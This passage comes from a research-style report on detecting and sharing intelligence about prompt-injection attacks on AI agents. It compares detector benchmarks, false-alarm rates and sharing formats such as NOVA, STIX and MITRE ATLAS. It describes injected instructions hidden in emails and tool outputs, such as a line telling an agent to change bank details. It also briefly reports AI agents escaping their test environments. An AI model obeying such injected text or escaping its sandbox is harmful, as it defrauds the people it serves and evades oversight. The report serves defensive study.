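Some detectors try to identify unfamiliar attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this would help. Llama Guard, a detector from Meta, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests when they were disguised with three types of jailbreak. The paper's own detector flags inputs that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance on each new attack.

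The method depends on the attack looking unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector and found that it never adapted to two new categories of harmful content, because the text looked like ordinary traffic. The outsider's line about bank details would probably look ordinary too.

### A test in a working product

Unlike Cisco, Ming and colleagues also report response times from a commercial product. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used their system since April 2026 to update its filter for chatbots. People first confirm that a threat has got past the filter and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless texts, check them and select those most useful for training, with extra weight on the kinds of mistake the current filter makes.

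Sangfor's update takes about 16 hours, or 24 when the model needs a second stage of training. People do about two hours of this work, mostly at the start. The older manual process took between 40 and 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and handed the other, an attack in a less widely used language, to human staff after two failed attempts. The update times exclude the wait for examples to accumulate and the final release review, so customers are exposed for longer than a day.

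Detection results for two of the threats show that an unfamiliar attack can cause either kind of error:

| Threat | Detection rate, original filter | Detection rate, after update | False-positive rate, original filter | False-positive rate, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

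The original filter missed most of the gambling requests and blocked two thirds of the harmless role play. The signature approach would have been poorly suited to the role-play problem, because the filter already caught nearly every attack there and had to learn which role play to allow.

The system releases an update only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. The updated filters also scored between 92 and 97 on three published jailbreak methods that Sangfor had not used in training, so they had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

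### From chatbots to agents

These experiments on rapid updating all concern requests that a user types to a chatbot. An agent's detector mostly screens tool output, so the improvements may not carry over. Liu found that where a detector worked depended on the form of its training texts, not on whether they shared attack strings with the test. A vendor that adds the outsider's line to its training data as a chat message may therefore do little to improve detection of the same line inside an invoice.

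*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar limit in probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations. Training them with closely matched harmless examples greatly reduced false alarms, but they missed more attacks in applications absent from training, especially attacks in plain text.

The best evidence for agents comes from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which tested a detector for injections that take effect only when some condition is met. The researchers hid the attacks in ordinary business emails and excluded from training 30% of the phrases used to build them. The detector caught 88.0% of attacks built from the excluded phrases, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. This is good evidence that it learned more than exact wording, although the same program generated the training and test attacks. The false-positive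 rate is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that reads 20 harmless emails per task would trigger at least one false alarm in about 62% of tasks if errors were independent.

Developers can also train the agent's own model on observed attacks. In *ToolHazard* (2026), a model trained on three injection strategies resisted three others almost as well as a model trained on all six. Such training could reduce the harm from attacks that a detector misses, but it takes longer to deliver than a signature, and customers who rent a model have to wait for its developer to retrain it.

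## How do organisations share intelligence about prompt attacks?

Cisco's nightly process protects only Cisco's customers. If Cisco found the outsider's invoice email tonight, a company using another vendor's filter would benefit only if Cisco shared the discovery. Cisco could share it at several levels of detail.

| What the sender shares | In the case of the invoice email | What the recipient can do with it |
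|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The injected line, word for word | Block copies of it, and use it to test or train a detector |
| Detection rule | A pattern for text telling an assistant to change bank details | Block copies and some rewordings |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection by email | Check whether existing defences cover it |
| Incident report | What the agent did and what it cost | Estimate the risk and tighten permissions |

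Software can act directly on the items near the top of the table, but those items go out of date faster and reveal more about the victim.

### Prompts as indicators

Thomas Roccia, a security researcher, argued for sharing prompts in SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025). He was responding to an Anthropic report on four cases in which people misused its model Claude, including one where they used it to run more than 100 social media bots. The report included no network addresses or other indicators of compromise (IOCs), and none of the prompts. Roccia used AI models to help him guess the prompts, then wrote detection rules for his guesses.

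One case involved fake recruiters, so one of Roccia's guessed prompts asks for a job advert to sound more professional. Honest recruiters routinely make the same request, so a rule based on this prompt would have little to distinguish them from fraudsters. Roccia says that his prompts are mostly assumptions, and the real ones might have contained something more distinctive.

Roccia's term for a pattern in a prompt that suggests attack or misuse is an indicator of prompt compromise. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his four types:

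- Prompt manipulation, which includes injections and jailbreaks.
- Abuse of legitimate functions, such as having a model write malware or a scam.
- Suspicious patterns, such as reused templates and disguised characters.
- Abnormal outputs, such as a model revealing its standing instructions.

The second type mostly concerns criminals who use a chatbot to prepare attacks on other people. The accounts department's agent would rarely receive such requests, so a large collection of them would do little to protect it.

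Researchers have also collected exact prompts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, describes a global competition that drew more than 600,000 attack prompts, twice as many as CrowdStrike advertises. As with Gandalf, players typed these prompts directly to a model.

### What a rule keeps when the wording changes

An invented and harmless example shows the weakness of exact text. Suppose a company wants to detect requests to water its plants, and has seen one. It could write this indicator:

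`[ai-prompt:value = 'Please water the office plants on Friday']`

The indicator matches that sentence and nothing else. Changing "Friday" to "Thursday" is enough to break it.

NOVA, an open-source rule language and matching program that Roccia created, keeps more of the meaning. Its rules look like YARA rules but can combine three kinds of condition. A NOVA rule for the same request might be:

```
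rule plant_watering
{
    keywords:
        $plants = "office plants"
    semantics:
        $watering = "asks someone to water plants at work" (0.6)
    llm:
        $request = "Is the writer asking for plants to be watered?" (0.7)
    condition:
        (keywords.$plants or semantics.$watering) and llm.$request
}
```

The keyword condition works like an ordinary signature. For the semantic condition, a small model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The program compares the two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

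similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The same calculation applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers. The condition holds if the similarity is at least the number in brackets, here 0.6.

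The third condition is a language-model judge with its own threshold. The rule would probably treat three sentences as follows.

| Sentence | Exact text | Keyword | Similarity | Language model | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please water the office plants on Friday | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Could you give the ferns at work a drink before the weekend? | No match | No match | Probable match | Probable match | Probable match |
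| The office plants died last winter | No match | Match | Uncertain | Probably no match | Probably no match |

How well a rule catches reworded attacks depends on how its author combines the conditions. If this rule required the keyword as well as the other two conditions, it would miss the sentence about ferns. Some shared rules do require particular words, so a rule with a semantic condition can still miss a paraphrase.

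The thresholds are also hard to transfer between systems. The documentation of skill-veil, a separate program that loads NOVA's public rules, describes a similarity threshold of 0.1 as broad, 0.35 as balanced and 0.9 as strict. These values apply only to a particular embedding model, because another model would score the same two sentences differently. Skill-veil also treats any condition it cannot run as false, though it lists the conditions it skipped. Without a connection to a language model, it would never match the plant rule, even on the original sentence.

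Language-model conditions can also require many model calls. A company that ran 50 such rules on each of 20 tool outputs could need 1,000 calls for a single task. That may be acceptable for searching yesterday's logs, one of the uses Roccia had in mind, but it is too slow for runtime blocking.

Nova Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection* lists seven general rule files and three named after hacking groups, such as Forest Blizzard. It gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for any of them. The only usage figures are counts of GitHub stars, which show how many people have bookmarked a project. *NOVA* (fr0gger, 2025), the project's first page under Roccia's username, shows that the program was still in beta and had 67 stars seven weeks after it appeared. By February 2026 the main program had 88 stars on Nova Hunting's page, and a related scanner for MCP servers had 274. These counts don't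 show how many organisations run the rules, and no public figures do.

### PromptIntel and the STIX format

Roccia also created PromptIntel, a public platform where contributors post adversarial prompts with labels and, often, a NOVA rule. dogesec, a company that makes threat-intelligence software, published one record in full. The prompt in that record is a request for a program that runs commands received over a network. The record labels this malware generation, lists GPT-4 as the model and includes the hashes of six malicious files. It had 95 views and no ratings. The severity is medium in the record but high in the rule inside it.

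Such a record needs a common format to reach a company's existing security software. The usual choice is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which many threat feeds use. STIX separates observations, such as a file, from indicators, which express a judgement and contain a pattern to match. This suits prompts because the same words can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. But STIX has no built-in object for a prompt, as dogesec explains, so the company defined one called `ai-prompt`.

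dogesec first used exact-text patterns for prompts, like the one for the plants. In a follow-up article it argued that these fail as soon as an attacker paraphrases, and put the whole NOVA rule inside the STIX indicator instead. STIX then only transports the rule. The recipient still needs software that can run NOVA, and a security tool that doesn't recognise the custom object may be unable to use the prompt at all.

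Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes a ready-made connector to OpenCTI, a platform on which security teams store and link threat intelligence. For every prompt, the connector stores the observed text and creates an indicator that matches that exact text. It adds a NOVA indicator only if the PromptIntel record contains a rule, so some prompts will arrive with only the exact-text indicator, which stops matching if a word changes. PromptIntel does not publish how many organisations import its records.

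The conversion can also distort a record. dogesec's version copies the average community rating into the confidence field, so a prompt that nobody has rated gets a confidence of 0. Filigran calculates its score from both the severity and the ratings, so the same prompt could look worthless in one system and serious in another. The record that dogesec reproduced names "anonymous researcher" as the threat actor, and the conversion would list that researcher alongside real criminals. A product that used this data to block prompts automatically would need human review or another check first.

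### Techniques in MITRE ATLAS

A description of an attack technique still applies however attackers reword their prompts, because it doesn't depend on specific wording. The main shared catalogue of techniques is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a US non-profit that also operates the public list of software vulnerabilities. ATLAS describes methods of attacking AI systems, with case studies and defences, and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional attacks.

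According to an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, the February 2026 edition of ATLAS had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques. Prompt injection is one technique, divided into direct and indirect forms, and jailbreaking is another. CrowdStrike's list of more than 200 techniques is much more detailed, so many of its entries would probably share a single ATLAS code. A shared code lets two companies agree that they have seen the same kind of attack, but it would not help either of them recognise the next malicious invoice email.

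Newer entries deal with agents. CIRCL mentions prompt "worms" that spread from one system to another, the poisoning of a model's reasoning trace, and indirect injections that reach agents further along a chain. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and several banks. By the April 2026 update, the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and over 10 defences to ATLAS. Some of these date from 2024 and 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter don't say how many concern agents.

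ATLAS also moved to monthly releases and published its first rapid response report, which analyses a recent incident without waiting for a full case study. A new filter separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps buyers see whether a product's list of threats reflects criminal practice or laboratory work. The project also wrote scripts that carry out attacks on a test system, including prompt injection against a company chatbot, and plans to release them. Customers may find these more useful than the catalogue, since running an attack shows whether a product stops it.

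### Incident reports

Unlike a rule or a technique, an incident report can include whether the attack succeeded, which tools the agent had, and how much damage followed. In October 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing to collect reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report through a website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives protected and anonymised data about incidents.

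Organisations therefore have a reason to contribute, and victims have some protection from publicity. However, outsiders cannot see what the group receives or how many of the reports involve prompt injection. MITRE has not published the number of submissions, and Cunningham and Dotter's account of the project's results gives figures for techniques and case studies but not for incidents.

### The US government's playbook

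A few months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which encourages companies to report AI security incidents voluntarily to the agency and its partners. Its checklist of what to send includes the adversarial prompt, the response that shows the attack worked, STIX indicators where available, the ATLAS techniques involved, the outside systems the model could reach and the severity of the harm. CISA says it will check, anonymise and enrich the information before passing it to others, subject to any limits on distribution.

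A completed checklist for the invoice email would give a researcher the injection, the agent's permissions and the changed account together, which no web scan can provide. But reporting is optional, and there are no public figures on how many companies have used the checklist.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs already pass threat information among companies in sectors such as finance and water. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of a sector. On 3 February 2026, the CISA official Nick Andersen told reporters that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already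 do. The government had not announced a launch by early December 2026.

Some in the industry doubt that a new body is necessary. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using current ISACs. A private organisation in Florida also opened under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025 (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025), so a vendor that advertises membership of "the AI-ISAC" is not referring to the government's centre.

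The government has moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026 it set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities, many of them found by AI (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle handles code defects that can be patched, so it would not cover malicious instructions in an email. In November the president's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share security information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CISA's role is unclear, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the agency had been absent from public discussion of the group.

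### Why organisations hold back

The most useful evidence of an attack often contains the most private data. The response that proves an attack worked may include the data the attacker wanted, and the invoice email names a supplier, an employee and an account. An organisation can remove these details before sharing the evidence, but an analyst needs some context to judge the attack, such as what the agent was allowed to do. Many companies would have little to share anyway because, according to dogesec, they rarely keep prompts as carefully as other security records. Sharing a detection rule is a good compromise because its author can describe the attack without including the customer's email.

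Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their prompt collections private, since sharing them would help competitors train detectors. CrowdStrike shares its taxonomy, which promotes its product, but not the prompts it uses to improve that product.

Legal protection for sharing this intelligence is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. According to CISA's playbook, the act covers AI-related information only if it meets those definitions, which Congress wrote before generative AI. An injected line might qualify more easily than the full log of an agent's session. The Government Accountability Office reported in November that experts consider uncertainty about liability a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy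 Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The act lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and for three days the following winter, and it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. A bill passed by the House would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate is deadlocked, partly because the chairman of the responsible committee wants to include a provision on free speech.

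The lapses may matter less than the industry's letters to Congress suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call that he had seen little change in sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But the alliance's members had established habits and agreements before the law lapsed, which companies deciding whether to share prompts for the first time don't have.

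Sharing can also help attackers. PromptIntel and the NOVA rules are open to everyone, so a criminal can read the prompts and test a draft attack against the rules. This gives away very little about common injections that are already on public websites, but it is a more serious concern for new techniques. CISA directs companies to send unpublished proofs of concept through a separate channel for vulnerabilities. A shared prompt can also act as an attack on its recipient. Unit 42's web report includes a directive to AI agents for this reason, and a security team whose assistant summarises a feed of exact prompts would run the same risk every day.

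Some weaknesses never reach a feed because the developer repairs them quietly. When a flaw is in software that customers install, the developer has to tell them to update, and usually publishes an advisory with a number from MITRE's vulnerability list. Anvilogic cites one such number for a prompt injection that led to code execution. When the flaw is in an assistant that the developer hosts, the developer can fix it for every customer at once and skip the advisory. There is no count of how often this happens. CNA reports that OpenAI and other AI companies took weeks or months to disclose a related problem, agents escaping their test environments, and revealed some cases only after independent researchers had found them. If a developer quietly repairs an injection flaw, a rival whose assistant has the same weakness may not hear of it until someone attacks the rival's customers.

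## How often do detectors catch attacks, and how often do they stop harmless work?

Shared rules and fast updates help only if the detector can tell attacks from ordinary text. Most published scores come from collections of prompts or documents, which look different from the records and confirmations that an agent's tools return. Liu tested detectors on tool outputs, so that study is the best guide to how they would behave inside an agent. It covers two language-model judges and fifteen publicly downloadable detectors, some of which require the user to accept a licence.

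### Harmless outputs from correct tool calls

Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs that are known to be harmless. Liu got them from two public sets of test tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack account, with places where an attacker could write text. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks supply the sequence of tool calls that solves each task.

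Liu ran those calls by script, without a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. The simulated data contained no planted attacks, so every output was harmless. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 outputs, and the 675 τ-bench tasks produced 1,533. For the inbox task, the same method would use a script to fetch the emails and file the invoices, with the outsider's email left out.

Next, Liu planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again, labelling an output as injected if it differed from what the same call had returned before. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching each output for the attack's text. But AgentDojo adds line breaks to long passages when it returns them, so the search labelled every output containing one widely used attack as harmless. Correct detections of that attack would then have looked like false alarms.

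AgentDojo has its own attack templates, and Liu used three of them to make 432 injected outputs, each with an instruction for the agent to take some action. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, another benchmark, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

Liu also used BIPIA, which contains emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted at the start, middle or end. BIPIA doesn't involve an agent, but people use it to choose detectors for agents. Liu cites a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison that used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

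### Results on three benchmarks

The table gives results for five of the fifteen detectors. For the detection columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test. The last two columns use the default threshold and count a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench tasks stopped |
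|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. PIGuard came first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it stopped most harmless tasks and, once adjusted to avoid that, missed nearly every attack. A team that relied on BIPIA would have chosen it. ProtectAI v2 is a free 2024 model from Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought, so its poor results are weak evidence about the product Palo Alto Networks sells now.

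Liu used a rank correlation to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the detectors. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, 0.28 could easily be chance. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

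False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, with a correlation of 0.67. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A vendor's false-positive rate on documents could therefore be accurate and still mislead a customer who wants to screen tool outputs.

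The detection figures are approximate. Liu set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on the same harmless texts used to measure them, whereas a customer would have to set it in advance. On AgentDojo, 1% is about six outputs, so a few unusual ones can shift the threshold substantially. The judge built on Llama caught 55.3% of AgentDojo injections, but the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's interval is 0% to 4.4%, so chance does not explain its failure there.

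The results in the two halves of the table also come from different settings. A customer using Horizon-Labs at its default threshold would get the false-alarm results, but might not get the 82.2%. Finding no false alarms in 339 outputs is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%.

### What the training data explains

Liu could check whether two detectors had trained on the tests, because enough about their training is public. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. BIPIA has a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, but none from the test half. The 95.1% in the table covers only the test half, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. But the same process generated both halves, and the attacks appear in the same kinds of email and table. The score therefore shows that PIGuard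 can recognise more attacks like BIPIA's, which is a much narrower conclusion than the one in the Mozilla.ai comparison, which rested on similar results.

PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu later hid in τ-bench's product names, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine, so training on an attack did not help PIGuard catch it once the surrounding text had changed.

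Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training set. Liu searched the five sources that contained agent data for exact copies of attacks from the three benchmarks and found none, though this search would have missed paraphrases. The sources did contain injections planted in documents and tool responses, the same form of text that the agent benchmarks use. Wolf Defender's training data is not public, and its developers report testing it on AgentDojo's attacks, so its AgentDojo score is a little more suspect.

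Shire and Kim found a similar limit when they tried to reduce false alarms through training. One of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data, yet flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics taken from public collections. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that resembled those examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. No threshold in any of five training runs kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be hard, so a third is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in normal use, though it might be close for a company whose staff write mostly about security.

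Detectors that examine an agent's actions have the same difficulty with unfamiliar data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors to find hijacked sessions from the record of tool calls. They measured each by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector trained and tested on AgentDojo sessions reached 0.996, but no detector trained on another benchmark, AgentDrift, scored above 0.52 on AgentDojo, including one of the same type.

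The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools that had appeared in training. The best detector could therefore gradually become one of the worst as a company connects its agents to new services. Occasionally hiding the tools' names during training largely removed the problem. AlignmentCheck, a language-model judge from Meta's LlamaFirewall, needed no training on either benchmark and reached 0.930 on AgentDojo.

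### Attacks the detectors miss

An average detection rate can hide a category of attacks that a detector mostly misses. Liu sorted BIPIA's attacks by aim and found that those asking for an unrelated task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them because of its training, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's own request, such as the false urgent payment in the inbox example, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. Liu's smaller judge did better on those code attacks than on attacks that change the answer.

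A company could run Sheltron and a judge together to catch the attacks that either one detects, but it would also get the false alarms of both. At its default threshold, Sheltron alone stopped 28.9% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports results for scams and fraud, the BIPIA category closest to the outsider's invoice. ProtectAI v2 missed 15 of 30 attacks and Prompt Guard 2 missed 10. With so few examples, Prompt Guard 2's true miss rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The two detectors differed much more on misinformation, where ProtectAI v2 missed 24 of 30 attacks and Prompt Guard 2 missed 3. These figures can't be compared with the ones in the table because Liu used different thresholds.

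### Ten thousand outputs a day

Even the best of these detection rates looks worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 tool outputs a day and one of them contains an injection. Its detector catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless outputs, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo. Then, on an average day,

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

attacks caught = 1 × 0.82 = 0.82

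There are roughly 120 false alarms for each attack caught, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless output in 12,000. Liu's two sets of harmless outputs total 1,872, too few to show whether any detector meets that standard. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's harmless outputs, which would mean about 70 false alarms a day.

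Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with showing that year that intrusion detection systems must raise very few false alarms to be useful. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later traced the excess to the rarity of attacks.

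Published tests make it easy to miss how many of a detector's alarms would be false in real use, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that monitor agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they trained had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms were real, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. When they changed which harmless sessions were in the test but kept the number of attacks the same, the share of alarms that were real varied between 3.9% and 11.7%. AlignmentCheck with an open model had a much better AUROC, but only 9.6% of its alarms were real.

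A 2% attack rate is also 200 times the rate in the 10,000-output example. It may overestimate the rate at most companies, though nobody has published a good measurement of how often agents in real use encounter injections.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the setting that Abbasi and colleagues studied, the detector examines finished sessions and sends suspicious ones to an analyst, so a false alarm wastes some of the analyst's time. With runtime blocking, it can stop the task. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and a task reads *n* of them, then

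share of harmless tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

provided the errors are independent. With *f* at 1% and ten outputs per task, the result is 9.6%. A company with 1,000 such tasks a day would lose about 96 of them to stop, on average, less than one attack.

The formula somewhat overestimates how many tasks stopped in Liu's results, partly because tasks vary in length and partly because false alarms are not quite independent and cluster in certain tasks. Agents read an average of 3.5 outputs per AgentDojo task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, so the formula predicts that about 70% of tasks would stop, but the actual figure was 59.8%. For ProtectAI v2, it predicts 71%, and the actual figure was 69.1%.

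Clustering also makes some jobs fail every time. Because PIGuard always flags the harmless password confirmation, an agent it protects could never finish a task that involves changing a password. Such a consistent error is easier to find and fix than a random one. The customer can exempt the tool that sends the confirmation, as long as attackers can't write to it.

### Instructions the agent needs

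AgentDojo's harmless outputs rarely contain instructions, so a detector can do well there by flagging anything that reads like one. Real web pages often contain useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, each with at least one helpful instruction in the data that the agent must read to finish. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice AgentDojo's 3.5. A false-positive rate of 1% per step would stop about 7% of tasks that long.

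Li and colleagues report that PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced task completion to almost zero because neither detector could tell helpful instructions from attacks. The result is more convincing because Li also helped create PIGuard, which was designed to reduce such false alarms.

*AutoDojo* (2026) gives completion rates for two agents on the same 60 tasks with no attack present. Both agents were weak, so they would have failed some of the tasks anyway.

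| Detector | Tasks completed by GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| ProtectAI | 1.7% | 1.7% |

With ProtectAI, each agent completed one of 60 tasks. These rates come from running the agents, so the agents had a chance to recover from dropped outputs. Liu's method counts every flagged output as a stopped task, but the agents here evidently recovered in few cases.

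Some detectors fail differently on long texts, flagging almost everything or almost nothing. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents, including an email-summarising task similar to the inbox example. Two flagged every text and another two flagged none. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but also flagged 95% of the harmless items, although it had flagged almost none of the short tool outputs in Liu's study. The original Prompt Guard flagged 1% of the harmless items and missed 98% of the attacks. The test used synthetic texts and only one style of attack, but it still shows that a vendor's results on short text may not hold for a full inbox.

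Short emails are easier for detectors. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The organisers also ran the contest's defences on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. The text classifier flagged none of them, which suggests a true false-positive rate below about 0.3% on similar mail. A language-model judge flagged 5.0%. If its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 46% of batches of twelve harmless emails. The organisers had aimed to keep each defence's false-positive rate below 5%, a reasonable target for a contest but far too high for an accounts department.

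### Larger judges

The judges in Liu's study were small by current standards, and larger ones can do much better. *PromptArmor* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find injected text in AgentDojo's outputs and remove it so the agent could continue. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of injections and falsely flagged 0.56% of harmless data. A small classifier in the same test missed 22.03% and falsely flagged 28.41%.

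These results may overstate the judge's accuracy. AgentDojo's templates are blunt instructions addressed to the model, and they were already public when GPT-4.1 came out, so its training data may have included them. Liu used a Llama model as one judge because its training data ended before AgentDojo existed. On web pages, where harmless instructions are common, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model, falsely flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.56%, a judge would raise 56 false alarms a day in the 10,000-output example, and a large model would have to check every output.

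### Simulated tools and fixed attacks

Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks came from public benchmarks. An attacker who knew which detector a company used could revise an attack until the detector missed it, and every detection rate would fall. The false-positive rates are more reliable because they don't depend on the attacker.

The tool outputs were also simulated. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records, whereas real tools return web pages, long documents and error messages. Liu's scripts made only correct calls, so the harmless outputs also leave out the results of mistaken searches and failed requests. Either difference could change the false-positive rate, because formatting has a large effect on it. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold dropped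 from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%. Stripping the web markup from software documentation cut the false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%.

A customer could easily do this cleaning before any text reaches the detector, but it would not help a detector that doesn't recognise the attacks. With the field names removed and the threshold set for 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Cleaning can also remove text in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. That is safe only if the agent also gets the cleaned version.

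### Commercial products

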